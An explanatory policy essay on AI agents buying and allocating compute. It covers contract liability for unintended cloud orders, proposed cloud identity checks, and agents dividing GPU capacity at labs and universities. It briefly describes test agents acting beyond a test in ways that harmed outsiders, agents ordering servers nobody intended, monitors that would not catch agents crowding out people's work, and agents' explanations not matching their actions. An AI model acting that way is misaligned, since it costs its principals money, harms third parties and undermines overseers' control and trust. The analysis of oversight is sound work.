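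More realistic tests can also harm people outside the test. AISI had given its agents internet access in the July test because a real attacker would have it. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after discovering what the agents had done. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them, and that it can now resume most of its testing. Tighter access protects outsiders but makes it harder to learn how an agent would behave with an ordinary connection and a working payment card.

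## Who answers for agents' use of capacity

Even if the researcher learns why her agent ordered a second server, she may still have to pay for it. The cloud company received an order with a valid key and supplied a working machine, so it will charge her $144 unless she has a legal reason to refuse.

### When an agent's order binds its principal

Under Ohio's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which Trellis reproduces, two parties' software agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. A customer therefore can't escape a purchase just because they were asleep when their agent made it. The provision also covers software that deals with a human seller. But it leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law, so it doesn't on its own settle what happens when an agent orders the wrong thing.

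The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, deals with unexpected orders in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law is a text for countries to copy into their own legislation, and it binds nobody until they do. UNCITRAL's published edition includes a December 2024 General Assembly resolution on the text.

Under Article 7, if the buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated order is, that procedure applies. Otherwise the order is the act of the person "who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome does not by itself change this. UNCITRAL notes in a working paper that an autonomous system's action can be hard to explain or trace to any party's will. Article 7 makes that tracing unnecessary because attribution depends on who was using the system.

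The phrase "for that purpose" is still open to dispute. If the researcher had asked her agent only to write code and it rented a server anyway, she could argue that she wasn't using it to rent anything. If the agent worked through the laboratory's account, the laboratory might be the user. Article 7 also applies only between the parties to the contract, so other law determines whether the researcher could recover her money from the company that built a faulty harness.

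A seller usually can't see the limits on an agent's authority. When a human employee overspends, the employer is often still bound by the purchase if the seller had good reason to think it was authorised. If a court treated software the same way, the researcher's $150 cap would not help her, because it exists only in her own software.

The model law offers some protection in Article 8, which countries may leave out. The seller can't rely on an order if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the principal didn't expect it.

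| Order | Could the researcher have expected it? | Should the seller have known she didn't? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second server after the first order timed out | Yes, because agents often repeat such orders | No, because many customers rent two | She pays |
| A one-day block for $997 instead of six hours | Perhaps not | No, because the order looks normal | She pays |
| 500 servers in a minute, from an account that has only ever rented one | No | Probably | The seller can't rely on the order |

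*An illustrative reading of Article 8. A court could decide differently.*

As the first row shows, the rule has the awkward effect that the better known a fault becomes, the harder it is for a principal to claim she didn't expect it. The operator in the DN42 case would have had trouble meeting the second condition, since AWS had little reason to think that repeated deployments were unintended. AWS reportedly reduced the bill, but this may have been goodwill, so it doesn't establish that other customers have a right to a reduction.

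Article 8 also applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties", and the cloud company normally writes the contract. The contract terms can already be strict, as the cancellation rules for AWS and Google bookings show. A customer whose agent books the wrong week may have no remedy unless the company chooses to offer one.

Businesses with more bargaining power could settle these points in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, drafted standard clauses for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The institute had not approved the draft as of 28 May.

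A smaller customer can at least have the seller enforce her limit. If the researcher asks for a quota of eight GPUs, the seller automatically refuses a second server. If the seller's system supplies one anyway, she has good evidence that the seller knew she didn't want it.

### What identity checks would catch

None of these rules helps a seller that doesn't know who its customer is. On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) presents the rule as a way to detect foreign cyberattacks and stop people from using US services against US interests.

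According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the proposed rule would require cloud companies to keep track of every customer's identity, verify the identities of foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024) adds that companies would have to verify the identities of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer. According to the National Law Review, the rule would also let the Commerce Department prohibit or restrict access to US cloud services.

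The public could comment until 29 April 2024. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since. The proposal rested on an executive order President Trump signed in 2021 and another President Biden signed in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which weakened the basis for the duty to report AI training.

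Even under a finished rule, a cloud company would learn little about an agent that buys through its principal's account. The company checks the account holder's identity, and the agent's orders then arrive under that name. The company knows whom to bill, but not whether a person or an agent placed an order, or whether the agent was working for its principal at the time. Zeng and colleagues found that outsiders can often divert an agent's resources without obtaining its credentials, and an identity check on the account would miss every such case.

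Splitting a purchase into small orders could also defeat the reporting duty. The law firm Baker Botts explains that this duty would apply when foreign persons train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. If such a model needed a million GPU-hours, an agent could buy them from 20 companies in orders of 1,000. A company that looked at each order separately would see 0.1% of the run, while one that added up all the customer's orders would see 50,000 GPU-hours, or 5%. The companies could see the whole run only if they shared a record of the orders.

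Dividing a training run among a few sites is realistic, since Palanciyan and colleagues trained one model across three supercomputers. Dividing it among 20 companies would be slow, because the machines have to exchange data constantly. The duty that Baker Botts describes would not cover an agent that rents servers only to run copies of an existing model, however many it rented, because the agent would not be training anything.

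| Purchase | Would the check identify someone? | Would the company have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| American principal's agent rents one server | Yes, though the company need not verify the name | No |
| Foreign principal's agent rents one server | Yes, and the company verifies the owner too | No |
| Foreign principal's agent trains a large model at one company | Yes | Yes, if the company connects the orders |
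| The same training, split among 20 companies | Yes, at each company | Perhaps not, since each sees only a part |
| Agent with no principal opens its own account | Only if it fails to pass as someone else | Depends on the use |

*Based on the law firms' summaries of the proposal.*

Identity checks would probably help most against an agent that has no account to borrow. The models that AISI tested on RepliBench struggled with the checks that financial services require, so similar checks at cloud companies could stop such an agent. The proposal is weaker against an agent that claims to be American, because companies would have to verify only foreign customers.

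Cloud companies could close part of the gap if they had account holders register each agent's key and then totaled the use of all keys under one owner. A record shared across companies would catch more, but it would also reveal customers' research plans to whoever ran it. For a purchase the size of the researcher's, the shared record would add very little security and expose a lot of information.

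### Who sets priorities inside AI developers

Even if a customer is verified and pays every bill, other people may think the machines should be used for something else. The question of how capacity should be used matters most at the companies that develop AI, which buy enormous amounts of it and increasingly have agents carry out their research.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports Anthropic's figures from September 2026, in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the next level, full autonomy, it would identify the problem and decide what work to do. Anthropic has not recorded full autonomy anywhere in its research. A model can therefore lead a task without having chosen it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*,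 published in June, describes deciding which problems are worth working on as the most senior level of work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses the allocation of computing capacity as one of its three measures. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the capacity that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the part used for research carried out by AI. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that Anthropic classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, which lowers both figures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warning that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. The figures show what the capacity was used for, but neither news report mentions who divided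 it or whether agents had any part in the decision.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still choose its research priorities and which ideas to pursue, and that they make the decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. It also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens.

That fraction is a poor measure of influence, because an important decision can be short. One line that starts a job on 1,000 GPUs for a day commits 24,000 GPU-hours. Agents' monitoring of runs also increased notably in the same data. An agent that stops one run and starts another moves capacity from one purpose to another, even if nobody calls it planning. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, so agents had many opportunities to make such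 small decisions.

OpenAI also describes capacity moving between projects. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. By these figures, Astra had held about a quarter of the GPUs in the analysis, and the total fell by about 2%.

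OpenAI cites anecdotal reports that researchers found other uses for the freed machines, so people probably made many of the choices about how to reuse them. But the company does not say who approved the new division of capacity, or whether agents proposed or started any of the replacement work.

Both companies published these accounts voluntarily and measured themselves. Anthropic's index draws on internal records such as Slack messages, and the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

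### How people fight over the same machines

Allocation can also be opaque when people control it. The senior Google researcher whose team lost part of its allocation was Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024. Hindustan Times reports that he left for OpenAI shortly after telling his team about the cut. Unnamed sources say that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory until August, has expressed frustration that long-term research gets too little capacity. Unnamed sources also say that co-founder Sergey Brin overrides the formal process.

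These accounts show that a senior person can override a process, that short-term work may win over long-term work, and that even a famous researcher can lose. They don't show whether Google's decisions were wrong. Everyone involved at least knew that a decision had been made and roughly who had made it. Shazeer could object, tell his colleagues and resign. If an agent had moved the same GPUs a few at a time, he might not have known whom to complain to.

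### The case for and against agents as allocators

Agents could speed up allocation. Suppose a training run crashes at 1 a.m. and frees 200 GPUs that nobody reassigns until 9 a.m. The company loses 1,600 GPU-hours, worth about $4,400 at October's transaction price. An agent could read the waiting proposals and start a suitable experiment within minutes. It could also apply the same criteria to a founder's favourite project and a junior researcher's, if the company prevented the founder from changing the agent's instructions.

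An organization can fill idle machines without giving agents control over priorities. A batch scheduler can run low-priority jobs on free GPUs and preempt them when more important work arrives. People can decide in advance which projects may use the spare hours, and the agent can pick experiments within those projects. Speed is a strong reason to let agents make decisions that can't wait until morning, but people have time to decide how much of the year's capacity goes to long-term research.

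The main argument against letting agents allocate capacity is that they may crowd people out. A company that gives more machines to whoever completes more experiments will favour agents, because they can run many at once. The number of completed experiments is a poor measure of their value, and OpenAI warns that such counts are easy to gather and hard to interpret.

The change could also happen without anyone choosing it. Suppose agents control 10% of a company's research capacity, and each month managers transfer 5% of whatever people still control because the agents' projects show quicker results. After *n* months, people control:

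90% × 0.95ⁿ

In this invented example, people give up 4.5% of the total capacity in the first month, which looks harmless. After 12 months, people control 49%. Nobody decides in any single month to put agents in charge of most of the research, so there may never be a meeting where anyone could object. Managers could reverse the trend, but they would have to notice it first.

Monitoring for harmful actions wouldn't necessarily reveal that agents are using too much capacity. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform. Its monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000. Running one more unpromising experiment breaks no rule, so there is no reason for such a monitor to block it, even if thousands of these experiments leave no capacity for a colleague's work.

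Contesting an agent's decision is also hard because the explanation it gives to the person who lost the machines may not reflect what it did, as AISI's cheating tests suggest. A company could require a recorded reason before each large transfer and let a named person reverse the transfer. Appeals have to be quick, because reversing a decision a week later doesn't return the hours that the other project has already used.

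### Displacement beyond the companies

On a publicly funded cluster, whether agents displace other people's work matters to more people than the cluster's users. People using agents on Harvard's cluster consumed 42.7% of its GPU-hours, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone else waited longer as a result. An agent's experiment also serves a person, who may be doing better science with it. Anyone judging the change needs to know who gains and who loses access.

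The gap between heavy and light users of agents can be large. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use spent more than $600 a day on model calls, at public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) reports that a few users seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. Those who prefer human help may lose that too. According to Fortune, several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, although OpenAI's own account mentions only one team that stopped entirely and others with falling attendance.

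A university could protect users' access without identifying agents. It could guarantee every active user 20 GPU-hours a week, whether the user or an agent submits the jobs, and share out the rest by its normal rules. For the 1,611 active users in the Harvard study, this would take about 32,000 GPU-hours a week, or about 10% of what 2,000 GPUs can provide. Many users would need less, and the unused hours could go to others. The right guarantee depends on what the cluster is for. A centre that trains students has a stronger reason to set it high than one built for a few very large simulations.

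Nobody in the commercial market answers for agents' use of capacity. Hindustan Times reports that rising prices and waits are crippling newcomers to AI, while some companies contract for more capacity than they need as a precaution. Agents may add to this demand, but people made the reported decisions to overbuy, and a large buyer's market power would matter even without agents.

### What outsiders would need to know

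A company could truthfully report either that people control all of its research capacity or that agents do. Suppose a manager approves a project with 10,000 GPU-hours, and an agent then chooses its 200 experiments. The company could attribute all of those hours to the manager, who approved the project, or to the agent, which chose the experiments. Useful disclosure therefore has to report each level of decision separately.

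| Figure to publish | What it would help outsiders judge |
|---|---|
| Share of GPU-hours for which a person chose the project, the experiment or neither | How far control has moved to agents |
| Names or roles of those who can change the division, and how often they do | Whether people use the control they have |
| Waiting times and refusals for people's own requests and for agents' requests | Whether people are losing access |
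| Share of capacity that sits idle | Whether letting agents allocate improves its use |
| Median time people take to approve an agent's large request | Whether approval involves any review |
| Agents' purchases above a stated price, and disputes over them | How often an agent commits money that nobody intended |

A single set of figures would not be very informative, because a company may have started with an unusual division of work between agents and people. Figures published regularly and calculated the same way would show a gradual shift. Companies must also publish the method, since they could lower the agents' reported share by counting automatic approvals as human choices.

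Outsiders also need someone to check the numbers, which proved difficult in the first major attempt. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff from the nonprofit METR examined internal data and interviewed researchers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and state which important evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check the reasoning that led from that evidence to the conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

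ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR.

That is a serious objection to publishing research methods or results from unreleased models, but a much weaker one to publishing the figures in the table. A company can publish the percentage of GPU-hours chosen by agents without revealing what the experiments were or how many GPUs it owns. Rivals might infer from waiting times how short of capacity the company is, so it could instead publish the ratio between people's waits and agents' waits, and let a reviewer see the actual times.
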